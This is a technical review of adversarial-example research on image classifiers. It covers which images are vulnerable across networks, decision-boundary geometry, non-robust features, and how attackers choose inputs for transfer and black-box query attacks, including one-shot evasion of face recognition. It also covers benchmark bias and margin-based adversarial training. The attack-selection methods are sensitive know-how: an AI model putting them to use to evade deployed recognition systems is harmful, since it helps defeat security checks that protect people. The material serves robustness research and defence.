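Here W₀ and W₁ are the trained weights, and σ is the sigmoid function. Raina and Gales trained the weights on 10,000 images that they had held back from the original training set and attacked with FGSM. For a new image, the detector averages the three probabilities and raises the average to a power of at least 1, because fewer images are attackable on every network than on any single one. The power doesn't affect the results, because it keeps the images in the same order and they chose the best threshold afterwards. They trained a similar detector for robust images.

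They compared the detector with confidence, the probability that the softmax gives to the predicted class. One version used the target network's own confidence, and another used the average confidence of the three known networks. The scores in the table are F1 scores. If a method selects S images, V images belong to the group it is looking for, and B images are in both, then

F1 = 2B / (S + V)

A perfect selection scores 1.

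| Images to find | Attack and dataset | Target's confidence | Other networks' confidence | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable on all four networks | FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 0.660 | 0.643 | 0.682 |
| Attackable on all four networks | FGSM, CIFAR-100 | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.831 |
| Attackable on all four networks | PGD, CIFAR-10 | 0.636 | 0.754 | 0.777 |
| Attackable on all four networks | PGD, CIFAR-100 | 0.846 | 0.871 | 0.893 |
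| Attackable on the target only | FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Attackable on the target only | FGSM, CIFAR-100 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Robust on all four networks | FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.251 |
| Robust on all four networks | FGSM, CIFAR-100 | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.565 |
| Robust on all four networks | PGD, CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.048 |
| Robust on all four networks | PGD, CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.233 |

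Raina and Gales lowered the thresholds to 0.03 and 0.10 for PGD, an attack the detector was not trained on. In the four rows for images attackable on every network, the detector beat the better of the two confidence scores by only 0.004 to 0.023.

### How many vulnerable images the networks share

F1 scores for different groups aren't comparable, because the score depends on how common the group is. A method that selects every image scores 2p/(1 + p), where p is the group's share of all images. That is 0.67 if the group makes up half of the images and 0.01 if it makes up 0.5%.

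The same formula puts an upper limit on p, each group's share of the test images. Raina and Gales report the best F1 score over all thresholds, and one of those thresholds selects every image, so a reported score F can't be below 2p/(1 + p). This means p is at most F/(2 − F). For images attackable on the target only, the lowest CIFAR-10 score under FGSM is 0.006, which limits the group to about 30 of the 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-100 the limit is about 90. The near-zero scores in those rows are therefore mostly due to how few such images there were.

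If each of the four networks had been vulnerable on a random half of the images, about 6% of the images would have been attackable on the target only. But an image is excluded from this group if even one of the other three networks is also vulnerable, so this is a weak test. Raina and Gales also report scores for images that were attackable on the target but not on all three of the others. The lowest FGSM scores, 0.206 on CIFAR-10 and 0.261 on CIFAR-100, imply that this group made up at most 12% and 15% of images, compared with 44% for random halves. Unless attackable images were rare overall, the networks must have shared most of them.

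The PGD results on CIFAR-10 support this too. The average confidence of the other three networks predicted which images could be attacked on the target better than the target's own confidence did, with an F1 score of 0.776 against 0.694. Averaging probably removes some of the noise in each network's confidence, but it could help only if similar images are difficult for the different networks. All four were undefended convolutional networks trained on the same datasets, so the result may not extend to other designs or to networks trained on different images.

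The results for robust images are harder to interpret. The detector's F1 scores of 0.048 and 0.233 under PGD are low, but at most 0.4% of CIFAR-10 images and 0.3% of CIFAR-100 images were robust on all four networks, so the detector did far better than chance. Raina and Gales present this as the detector's main strength.

However, it's doubtful whether those images were robust. The PGD threshold of 0.10 is about 25 brightness steps, and the undefended networks of Asante and colleagues had no robust images left at 8 brightness steps. Raina and Gales ran PGD for only eight iterations, so it may have missed adversarial versions of some images they counted as robust. For images robust on the target only, the CIFAR-10 scores under PGD were between 0.11 and 0.22, much higher than for images robust on all four networks. This suggests that most of the apparent robustness was specific to one network,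 as one would expect if it came from masked gradients.

Raina and Gales also used the detector to choose images for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Attacking and training on the 40% of images it ranked most attackable made the Wide ResNet nearly as robust as using all of them. At every share of images they tried, the detector's choices worked better than random images or those with the most uncertain predictions. But the images came from the held-back set they had used to train the detector, so they had already attacked every image on three other networks. The 60% reduction in attacks therefore applies only to someone who already has a trained detector.

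### Why confidence and the logit margin can give different results

Raina and Gales concluded that uncertainty is an inadequate proxy for the distance to the decision boundary. But Ngnawé and colleagues found that the logit margin detects vulnerable images well on nearly all the adversarially trained networks they tested. Both findings could be right, because the two groups used different scores on different kinds of network.

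With two classes, ranking images by confidence gives the same order as ranking them by logit margin. With more classes, the orders can differ because confidence also depends on how far the highest logit is above each of the remaining ones. If the highest logit for one CIFAR-10 image leads all nine others by 3, the logit margin is 3 and the confidence is 1/(1 + 9e^−3), or about 0.69. If the highest logit for another image leads one class by 2.5 and the rest by enough that they barely affect the confidence, the margin is smaller but the confidence is higher, at about 0.92. With 100 classes, the two measures can differ more because more trailing classes affect the confidence.

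Confidence also loses information near 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, images with logit margins of 20 and 40 both get a confidence of exactly 1 if the other classes' logits are low enough, so they tie. Undefended networks are often very confident, and such ties might partly explain why confidence has performed poorly on robust images. Using the logit margin instead would avoid these ties.

The type of network probably matters more, because adversarial training tends to flatten the boundary. For MD0, one of the adversarially trained networks, the logit margin had a 23% false-alarm rate at 95% recall, which would give an F1 score of about 0.87 if half of the images were vulnerable. On Raina and Gales's undefended Wide ResNet, the target's confidence had an F1 score of 0.69 for finding all the attackable CIFAR-10 images, which made up at most 52% of the images under FGSM. Their use of FGSM to measure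 distance may also have reduced the scores, since an error in the measured distance lowers every predictor's score.

Their CIFAR-10 results under FGSM don't fully support their conclusion either. The target's confidence was slightly better than the detector at finding all the images attackable on the target (0.693 against 0.683). The detector did better on CIFAR-100 and under PGD. Settling the question would require computing both scores on the same undefended and adversarially trained networks and comparing them with margins from a strong attack.

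### Changing the network or the data

Adversarial training offers another way to compare networks. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) averaged each training image's loss under attack over all the epochs (passes through the training data). They scored its difficulty as the share of images with a higher average loss, counting ties as half, so the hardest images score close to 0. They report that the score depends mainly on the data and the type of perturbation, and hardly at all on the architecture or the length of training. The easiest images of each class looked very similar, while the hardest were varied, and some were ambiguous or mislabeled.

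This is some of the most direct support for treating vulnerability as a property of the input, but a high loss does not imply a small input margin. A cat photograph mislabelled as a dog will have a high loss on any accurate network, even if it lies so far inside the cat region that no small perturbation could change the prediction. Averaging over epochs also smooths out differences between training runs that might matter to an attacker, who attacks only the finished network.

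*Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) compares adversarial examples for one image on several networks that differ only in their random starting weights, and finds that these examples are scattered in different directions. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because an image can be equally vulnerable on two networks that require completely different perturbations. The comparison also scales all the distances to a common size, so it can't show whether the image was closer to the boundary on some networks than on others.

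Changes to the training data can move the boundary even if the network's design stays the same. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) reports that robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 shifts when the images are transformed without changing their meaning. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) showed a more local effect in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*. They took a CIFAR-10 network with 90% accuracy, replaced 100 of its training images with correctly labeled DeepFool adversarial examples, and trained it a little further. Accuracy stayed at 90%, but the boundary moved much farther away from those 100 images in the direction of the original perturbation. It changed far less around 1,000 unaltered training images.

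An image's vulnerability can't be a fixed property of its pixels, because the same photograph can be easy or hard to attack in a given direction depending on whether a perturbed copy was in the training set. Different networks can still be vulnerable on the same ordinary images if they learn from the same data in similar ways.

### Directions that separate the classes

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues give a reason to expect this agreement. They argue that a network's decision boundary is close to the data only along discriminative directions, which are those that help tell the classes apart in the training set. They add that the network hardly responds to changes in other directions.

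They first tested the idea on artificial data with 100 dimensions, in which one direction separated two classes and the other 99 contained only noise. A network with ten hidden layers classified every test point correctly. The median distance from a test point to the decision boundary was 2.5 along the useful direction, 12.4 when the perturbation had to be at right angles to it, and 102 when the perturbation was also confined to a random three-dimensional subspace.

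For photographs, nobody knows the useful directions beforehand, so the team divided each image into frequencies. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe fine detail. The team then measured the distance to the boundary in each frequency band, using a version of DeepFool limited to one band at a time. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close in the low frequencies and far in the high ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were more even across bands.

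This pattern might have come from the design of convolutional networks. To test this, the team swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the altered images. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies along with the information, although the new pattern wasn't an exact mirror image of the old one. The team also removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. The retrained network hardly responded to high-frequency changes, and its accuracy on the original test images fell by only about 3%. A network trained on the original images classified just 27% of the filtered ones correctly, so it had been using the high frequencies.

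These experiments are strong evidence that the data determine the directions in which the boundary is close, but weaker evidence about which images are vulnerable, because the main results are medians over many images. An image with only a faint version of its class's typical patterns would probably be closer to the boundary than one with a strong version, on any network that uses those patterns. But the team didn't rank images or compare the rankings between networks. They also warn that, unlike support vectors, the training points that hold a deep network's boundary in place need not be the closest to it, which makes them harder to identify.

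Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, reached a similar conclusion from the boundary's curvature. They found the directions in which the boundary curved most on average across many images, and removed everything else from the test images. A relatively small number of these directions was often enough for the network to classify most images as before, while the flattest directions contributed almost nothing. DeepFool also needed the highly curved directions to find small perturbations. Jetley and colleagues conclude that a defence can't suppress the vulnerable directions without losing accuracy.

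Jetley and colleagues also plotted how a class score changes as one of these patterns becomes stronger or weaker in different images. The curves had nearly the same shape for most images and differed mainly in height. This could explain why the logit margin works in the cases where it does. Suppose the gap between two scores is m − t² for every image, where m is the image's logit margin and t is the distance moved along a shared direction. The gap closes at t = √m, so an image with a margin of 4 is 2 units from the boundary along that direction, and one with a margin of 9 is 3 units away. Sorting the images by logit margin would then also sort them by this distance. They didn't test this consequence, and their networks were undefended.

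### Non-robust features

A pattern can be useful for classification even if a tiny change to the input can easily reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks learn many such patterns, which they called non-robust features, and that adversarial perturbations work by adding or removing them. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) describe the theory and repeat its main experiment.

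In the theory, a feature is a function that measures how strongly an image shows some signal. A feature is useful if its value for the correct class is high on average over the data, and robustly useful if that average stays high when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

To test whether perturbations contain such features, Crawford and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 images so that a network would give them randomly chosen wrong labels. They then trained a new network on the perturbed images with those wrong labels. A picture of a dog might be labeled "ship", even though a person would see nothing in it that suggested a ship. The new network still classified 62.0% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in images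 of real ships.

They also ran a harder version in which each class always received the label of the next class in the list. The visible content then predicted the training labels perfectly, but a network that relied on it would misclassify ordinary images. The new network still classified 33.4% of ordinary images correctly. Networks trained on the same photographs can learn the same non-robust features, which would put their decision boundaries close to the data in similar directions.

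*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, gives a different reason why adversarial examples work on several networks, which is that the adversarial examples for one network occupy a subspace with so many dimensions that it is likely to intersect another network's. That would explain some agreement between perturbations without any shared features, but not why particular images are more vulnerable.

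### Bugs specific to one network

Some adversarial examples don't seem to use features of the data at all. Crawford and colleagues call these adversarial bugs and identify them by checking whether a perturbation also affects similar networks. They trained four more networks with the same design and method as the attacked one but different random starting weights, and averaged their outputs. For a clean image x and its adversarial example x′, the score is

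JS_Δ = JS(f̃(x), f̃(x′)) / ρ

where f̃ is the average output and JS is the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of class probabilities differ. The divisor ρ is the average distance between clean images of the two classes. A score of 1 means that the perturbation changes the other networks' output as much as replacing the image with one from the wrong class would. A score near 0 means that it hardly affects them.

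The table shows how often successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 had low scores. Both networks were ResNet-50s, and the attack ran for 100 steps towards a chosen wrong class.

| Network | Budget | Robust accuracy | Score below 0.01 | Score below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| Undefended | 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| Undefended | 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
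| Undefended | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5/255 | 78.8% | 9.0% | 42.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 16/255 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 24.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 3.5% |

At small budgets, most successful attacks on the undefended network exploited weaknesses that the other networks largely lacked. Even the 0.10 cutoff is strict. Suppose there are two classes and the networks give the correct one a probability of 0.9 on clean images of either class. A perturbation that lowers this to 0.8 would fool none of them on average, but it would score about 0.16, which is too high to count as a bug. So the proportion of perturbations that fail on the other networks is probably higher than the table shows.

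Random changes to the image also undo most bugs. Crawford and colleagues used a modified attack to create adversarial examples that fooled one network while leaving the other networks' output unchanged. After a random flip, crop, rotation or colour change of the kind used in training, 86% of these images returned to their original class, whereas ordinary PGD examples kept the wrong class 95% of the time.

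Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly, can remove many of the network's own bugs while leaving the vulnerability that comes from the data almost unchanged. At a budget of 1/255, it raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of successful attacks with scores below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the perturbation needed to change features that the networks share still had an average L2 length of 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61.

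The method assumes that networks trained from different starting points learn nearly the same features. If all ResNet-50s shared a weakness because of their design, the score would count it as a feature of the data. Crawford and colleagues also regard bugs and feature-based examples as the ends of a continuum, so the percentages depend on the chosen cutoff.

Crawford and colleagues' results help explain why Raina and Gales found so much agreement between networks. Raina and Gales set the threshold for an attackable image at 0.05 under FGSM and 0.03 under PGD, or about 13/255 and 8/255. At 8/255, almost none of the successful attacks on Crawford and colleagues' undefended network were bugs. Raina and Gales therefore compared networks at budgets where shared features dominate.

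Nazemi and Fieguth's selection worked best at perturbation budgets from 0.001 to 0.01, or roughly 0.3/255 to 2.5/255, where bugs are common. On undefended CIFAR-10 networks, the best attacks need a median L2 perturbation of about 0.1, well below the 0.38 needed to change shared features. The nearest boundary point is therefore probably often specific to the network. If so, ranking images by their exact input margins could give results that vary more between networks than sorting them by whether they can be attacked at 8/255.

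Still, a perturbation that fails on another network doesn't prove that the image is safe there. Each network may be vulnerable to a different perturbation of the same image, perhaps because the image is close to the decision boundary on all of them. Testing this would require measuring the same images' input margins on several networks and correlating them. Raina and Gales report such correlations only between attacks.

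### What rival theories predict

According to Jetley and colleagues, Tanay and Griffin's boundary-tilting theory attributes vulnerability to the angle at which the decision boundary meets the data manifold, the thin sheet of input space that contains realistic images. Suppose the data lie along a straight line and a flat boundary crosses it at an angle θ. An image at distance a from the crossing point, measured along the line, has an input margin of a · sin θ. The margin is a when the boundary is perpendicular to the line, and only about a tenth of that at 6 degrees. Tilting the boundary shrinks every margin by the same factor, so in this simple case the network determines how vulnerable the images are overall but doesn't change their order, which depends on their position along the line. The images could then have the same vulnerability ranking in networks with very different robustness.

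Other theories focus more on directions that lead away from the data. According to Nazemi and Fieguth's summary, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attribute adversarial examples to networks learning their boundaries from a low-dimensional sheet of data and not generalising well enough beyond it. Training examples do little to constrain the boundary off the sheet, so its distance from an image in those directions could vary with the starting weights or the training method. Different networks would then probably have fewer vulnerable images in common, unless their designs lead them to place the boundary similarly where there is no data.

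In the dimpled-manifold theory, the decision boundary lies very close to the whole sheet of realistic images, with shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. If so, every image would be vulnerable on an undefended network, and its input margin would depend on the depth of the dimple around it. An image's distance from the other classes along the sheet would be a poor guide to that depth.

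Few images were attackable only on Raina and Gales's target network, which fits boundary tilting better than a purely accidental boundary off the sheet. But if every network has shallow dimples, a budget of 8/255 or more could cross nearly all of them, and the networks would agree for that reason. The theories differ more clearly at very small budgets, where the bugs found by Crawford and colleagues suggest that accidents of training matter.

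## Choosing which inputs to attack

Selecting inputs helps an attacker who needs a certain number of successes and has a pool of images to choose from. If an attack succeeds on a share p of the images, getting k successes takes about k/p attempts in random order, but only k with a perfect ordering. Selection doesn't help an attacker who has to make a network misclassify one particular image, such as a photograph of their own face.

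With full access to an undefended network, p is close to 1. At a success rate of 99%, ten successes take about 10.1 attempts in random order, so perfect prediction would save only about 0.1 attempts, and each attempt takes little computing time. Success rates can be far lower when the attacker can't see inside the target network. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) attacked other networks to find inputs that would make a hidden ImageNet network choose a specific wrong class, and only 3.4% succeeded. At that rate, ten successes take nearly 300 attempts, and each attempt may cost the attacker a fee or alert the defender.

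### Attacks through a stand-in network

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the perturbation on a substitute network for the same task, then tries it on the hidden target. The usual measure of success, according to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), is the fooling rate. This is the fraction of adversarial examples fooling the substitute that also fool the target.

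This measure already involves some selection. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) notes that it equals the target's error rate when the attacker first discards every example that failed on the stand-in. Suppose an attacker starts with 1,000 images, fools the stand-in on 600 and fools the target on 300 of those. The fooling rate is 50%, but the attack worked on only 30% of the original images.

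A strong white-box attack doesn't necessarily transfer well. In the same 2016 experiments, examples from one-step FGSM transferred most often, and those from an iterative attack aimed at the least likely class transferred least often. Larger perturbations also transferred more often, which fits Crawford and colleagues' later finding that small perturbations often exploit weaknesses specific to one network.

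### Which images transfer

*Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku et al., 2021) measured how much the transfer of adversarial examples between networks depends on the source image. The study used seven ImageNet networks: five convolutional networks (AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and two vision transformers (ViT-B and ViT-L), which process an image as a sequence of patches. It kept only the 19,025 validation images that all seven networks classified correctly, 38% of the total.

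They attacked every image on every network with PGD, Carlini-Wagner and a momentum version of iterative FGSM, which carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps. They then tested the results on the other six networks. Seven networks give 42 ordered pairs of stand-in and target, so there were about 2.4 million transfer tests across the three attacks. The attacks transferred in 825,005 of these tests, or 34%. The rate was 67% for the momentum attack, 22% for PGD and 14% for Carlini-Wagner.

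These rates are probably higher than a real attacker could expect. The L-infinity limit was 38 brightness steps, almost five times the usual 8. Ozbulak and colleagues also checked the other networks after every step of the attack and saved the smallest perturbation that worked. An attacker with a hidden target has to decide when to stop without that information.

Some images transferred much more often than others. Averaged over the three attacks, 585 images transferred for fewer than 5 of the 42 pairs, and 1,743 transferred for more than 25. To predict which images would transfer often without attacking them, Ozbulak and colleagues tried several scores, including the ratio of the second-highest class probability to the highest. This ratio equals e^(−m), where m is the logit margin, so sorting images by the ratio is the same as sorting them by logit margin in reverse. The experiment therefore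 tests the logit margin on undefended networks, which Ngnawé and colleagues didn't do, but it measures transfer more directly than it measures distance to the boundary.

The table shows how often PGD examples transferred for the 10% of images with the largest logit margins, for all images, and for the 10% with the smallest margins.

| Stand-in and target | Largest margins | All images | Smallest margins |
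|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L to AlexNet | 1.7% | 34.2% | 88.2% |
| AlexNet to SqueezeNet | 5.6% | 47.8% | 94.0% |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | 5.4% | 33.6% | 75.4% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 7.4% | 29.4% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 5.4% | 27.7% | 73.2% |
| ViT-L to ViT-B | 52.6% | 67.2% | 86.0% |
| ViT-B to ViT-L | 27.5% | 44.7% | 72.8% |

Against AlexNet, an attacker who used only the images with the smallest margins would succeed on 88% of attempts instead of 34%, or about 2.6 times as often. Choosing images by margin matters less when the attack is stronger. With momentum, the attack on the same pair of networks succeeded 81% of the time for images with the largest margins and 99% for those with the smallest.

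Ozbulak and colleagues don't specify which network's probabilities they sorted by. An attacker can always compute the ratio on the stand-in but may not be able to see the target's probabilities, so an attacker might achieve less than the table suggests.

They also changed the images without an attack, by adding random noise or shifting every pixel value by the same amount, again by at most 38 steps. For 9,615 images, about half the total, at least one of these changes caused at least one network to misclassify it. The test was lenient, because each image received all 76 possible shifts and repeated draws of noise, and a single error by the weakest network was enough to count. But adversarial examples made from these images transferred far more often than those made from the rest, so an attacker can use plain noise to find promising images without computing gradients.

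### Ordering a batch of attacks

Suya and colleagues used predictions of this kind to decide which images to attack first. In their batch attack, the attacker has a pool of images, sees the target model's class probabilities, and wants as many adversarial examples as possible from a limited number of queries. In the main experiment, the pool contained 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and the target was the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

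The attacker first runs PGD on three undefended stand-in models together and submits each result to the target, which takes one query per image. If the result doesn't fool the target, the attacker uses the failed example to start AutoZOOM, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from queries, and runs it for up to 4,000 queries.

For the one-query attempts, Suya and colleagues started with the images for which PGD had fooled the most stand-ins, breaking ties in favor of those that had needed the fewest PGD steps. With undefended stand-ins, about 100 of the 1,000 examples transferred, and finding ten of them took 20 queries on average, compared with 101 in random order. With two adversarially trained stand-ins, about 400 examples transferred, and finding ten took 12 queries instead of 26. An attacker using undefended stand-ins in random order would save about 75 queries by switching to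 the adversarially trained ones, or about 80 by ordering the images.

For the remaining images, the attacker can use the target's response to the failed attempt. Suya and colleagues calculated each perturbed image's logit margin, which is the log probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong class, and attacked the images with the smallest margins first. With the undefended stand-ins, ten more successes took 1,248 queries in this order, compared with 3,465 when sorting by PGD steps and 26,336 in random order.

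In the paper, the full strategy needed 20 queries for ten successes, while attacking each image to the end in random order needed 24,054. Most of this difference comes from trying all the one-query attempts before starting any long search. Even in random order, those attempts would have produced ten successes in about 100 queries.

The random strategy uses so many queries because most of them go to images on which the attack fails. AutoZOOM failed on about 35% of the images and used the full 4,000 queries on each of those, about 84% of its total. A lower query limit per image would avoid some of this waste without having to predict which attacks will succeed.

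Suya and colleagues also tested an attack without stand-ins. AutoZOOM starts from the clean image, and the target's scores for the clean images determine the order in which they are attacked. This is close to selecting potential adversarial samples in advance. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, ten successes took 1,070 queries in this order and 25,005 in random order. The 1,070 presumably includes one query to score each of the 1,000 images, so the attacks themselves took about 70.

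On an undefended ImageNet network, the same approach needed 32,490 queries for its first success, compared with 22,178 for random order. For ten successes, it needed fewer queries than random order, 257,594 compared with 421,365. Suya and colleagues suspect that the network overfits to natural images, which would make its scores on them less informative. The attack also had a harder goal, the least likely class, so they ordered the images by the gap between that class's score and the highest score. This gap can be large even if the image is close to the boundary with another class. The result for a single success is also imprecise because the pool had only 100 images.

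### Choosing the best example for one attempt

Someone trying to get past a face recognition system at an airport may have only one attempt. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, address this case by testing each adversarial example on more stand-ins before using it. They define its expected transferability as the probability that it fools a network drawn at random from all those the target might be. They estimate this with

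S(x′) = average over the extra stand-ins of (1 − p(y | x′))

where x′ is the adversarial example and p(y | x′) is the probability that a stand-in gives to the correct class y. If three stand-ins give the correct class probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, the score is 0.6. Simply counting how many of the three it fools would allow only four different scores, leaving many examples tied.

They measured success with "transferability at k", the share of the k highest-ranked examples that fool the target. If k includes every example, this is the ordinary success rate. They tested five architectures on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, chest X-rays and road signs, which gave 100 combinations of dataset, stand-in and target. The target and the stand-ins had different architectures, except in some tests that used two transformers of different sizes. For small k, the ranking was close to the best possible, and the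 examples it picked were often nearly certain to fool the target.

Ranking by the stand-in's confidence on the clean image, or by how much random noise changed that confidence, worked much less well. These methods helped in only 45 of the 100 combinations, and only when k was 1. This seems to contradict Ozbulak and colleagues, who found that clean-image probabilities separated easy images from hard ones very clearly.

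The perturbation budget probably explains part of the disagreement. Levy and colleagues used 1/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on the other datasets, while Ozbulak and colleagues used 38/255. At 1/255, the network-specific weaknesses that Crawford and colleagues found are common. In one of Levy and colleagues' ImageNet tests at that budget, PGD fooled the stand-in on 98% of images but a target with the same architecture on only about 20%. Testing a perturbation on other networks can show whether it exploits such a weakness, which can't be learned from the clean image's score.

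Levy and colleagues' method therefore serves a different purpose from Nazemi and Fieguth's. It requires the attacker to perturb every candidate image before ranking any of them, so it can't reduce the number of white-box attacks. It is sensible when the attacker has ample computing power but can make few attempts on the target.

### Can an attacker predict a single transfer?

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, concluded that predicting whether a given example will fool a hidden target model is practically impossible. They trained one stand-in model and 100 targets that differed only in their random starting weights. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 MNIST images and counted how many targets each example fooled. They repeated the experiment with 100 CIFAR-10 images and VGG19, the architecture that Nazemi and Fieguth used. Elovici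 later worked on the ranking method too.

Their results show that choosing a better image helps more than choosing a better perturbation of the same image, especially on MNIST. On MNIST, an average example fooled 8% of the targets, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points over all examples but only 2 points, on average, among examples made from the same image. On CIFAR-10, the average was 36%, with standard deviations of 45 points overall and 19 points within an image.

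The figures also suggest that transfer is easier to predict than Katzir and Elovici conclude. If T is the share of targets that an example fools, then an example that has fooled one target will fool another with a probability of about

(average of T²) / (average of T) = (0.45² + 0.36²) / 0.36 ≈ 0.92

on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.36 for an example that nobody has tested. On MNIST, the probability rises from 0.08 to about 0.48. Testing on even one extra network would thus be very informative, provided that it resembles the target as closely as these networks resembled one another.

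Katzir and Elovici didn't test this kind of prediction. They attacked two stand-ins with identical settings to show how much the choice of stand-in matters, then compared how the two examples performed on the targets. Excluding examples that fooled no target, the outcomes agreed only 27% of the time. But the two attacks produced different perturbations, so the comparison doesn't show whether a single perturbation behaves consistently across networks.

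Katzir and Elovici's evidence is stronger for targets of a very different type. When they replaced the MNIST networks with random forests, which combine many decision trees, individual examples' success rates on the forests had a correlation of only 0.24 with their success rates on the networks. An attacker who knows nothing about the target can't be sure that any set of stand-ins represents it. Katzir and Elovici also consider attackers for whom even a 20% risk of failure is too high, and a ranking can't give those attackers certainty.

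### What selection does to a benchmark

Image selection can also distort comparisons between attacks or defences. Ozbulak and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 images each and compared the lowest and highest transfer rates. For PGD examples transferred from ViT-B to ViT-L, the rates ranged from 38.7% to 51.2%, the 12.5-point difference reported in the abstract. Their tables contain slightly larger differences, up to 13.6 points for AlexNet to SqueezeNet. The average perturbation size also varied between samples by up to 0.03 in the L-infinity norm, roughly the entire usual budget.

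The 12.5-point gap is between the two most extreme of 10,000 samples, and ordinary sampling error is enough to explain it. If the true rate is 44.7%, a random sample of 1,000 from these images has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the extremes of 10,000 samples should be about 12 points apart. A single random sample will usually give a rate within 3 points of the true one. Two papers with separate samples could easily differ by 4 points by chance, so a smaller advantage for a new attack is weak evidence that it is better unless both attacks were tested on the same images.

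Non-random selection can distort results much more. In transfers from ViT-B to ViT-L, the momentum attack succeeded on 63.6% of all images, 19 points more than PGD. On the images with the smallest margins, the momentum attack succeeded on 75.7% and PGD on 72.8%. Comparing PGD's result on the small-margin images with the momentum attack's result on all images would wrongly suggest that PGD transfers better. Similarly, the developer of a defence could make it look stronger by testing it on images with large margins.

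Researchers can unintentionally skew a robustness comparison through their choice of images. They often keep only the images that every network in the comparison classifies correctly, as Ozbulak and colleagues did. Adding a weak network then removes the images it misclassifies, many of which are probably close to the other networks' decision boundaries too. The other networks would look more robust even though they hadn't changed.

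Ozbulak and colleagues recommend dropping the images with the largest and smallest margins. Keeping only the middle half reduced the range of transfer rates from 12.5 to 7.6 points, but random sampling does not easily explain this drop. The sampling error of a success rate depends on the rate and the number of images, and neither changed much, so the range should still have been more than 11 points. Filtering also changes what the benchmark measures, since it lowered the average rate from 44.7% to 42.0%. Using more images, and the same ones for every attack, would be safer.

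A developer looking for faults can use test prioritisation, which means starting with the inputs most likely to reveal one. This saves time if a person has to examine each failure. In the ViT-B to ViT-L comparison, 100 images with the smallest margins would produce about 73 failures, compared with 45 for random images. However, many of these failures may be of little interest. Ozbulak and colleagues noticed that models often assigned transferred examples to a very similar class, such as another breed of brown dog.

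The developer can still estimate the overall failure rate by testing some images from every part of the ranking and weighting the results. PGD transferred for 32.2% of the quarter with the largest margins, 42.0% of the middle half and 63.0% of the quarter with the smallest. The weighted average is

0.25 × 32.2% + 0.5 × 42.0% + 0.25 × 63.0% = 44.8%

which matches the rate for all images, apart from rounding. Testing only the last quarter and reporting 63.0% would overstate the network's vulnerability by 18 points.

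## Giving vulnerable inputs more weight in training

A developer can also use a vulnerability ranking in training, by concentrating on the images near the decision boundary. Ordinary adversarial training gives every image the same perturbation budget and counts every loss equally. A more general version minimises

(1/n) Σ w_i · max J(x_i + r, y_i), subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε_i

where w_i is the weight of image i and ε_i is its budget. Setting every w_i to 1 and every ε_i to the same ε gives the ordinary method.

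*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), which introduced the GAIRAT method, argues that weighting all training images equally wastes a network's capacity. Networks that could easily fit all the clean training images still made errors on the adversarial ones after 100 epochs, so the paper proposes using the limited capacity on the images that most affect the boundary. It compares images near the boundary to support vectors, which a support vector machine's loss identifies automatically. The paper argues that in adversarial training, the network learns to avoid large losses on adversarial examples, so the size of the loss no longer clearly shows which images matter.

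### A separate budget for each image

*MMA Training* adjusts the budgets. Its objective is to minimise

Σ max(0, d_max − d(x_i)) + β · Σ J(x_j, y_j)

where the first sum covers the correctly classified images, the second covers the misclassified ones, and β balances the two. Here d(x) is the input margin, and d_max is a cap above which a larger margin earns no further reward.

The margin is hard to increase directly, because computing it means solving an attack problem whose answer changes with the network. The paper proves that lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point, in a suitably small step, increases the margin. The method runs PGD on each image, searches along the direction PGD found until it reaches the boundary, and uses the distance to that point as the image's budget. A third of the loss on correctly classified images comes from their clean versions, because without this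 term the loss became so flat around the images that PGD had trouble finding the boundary.

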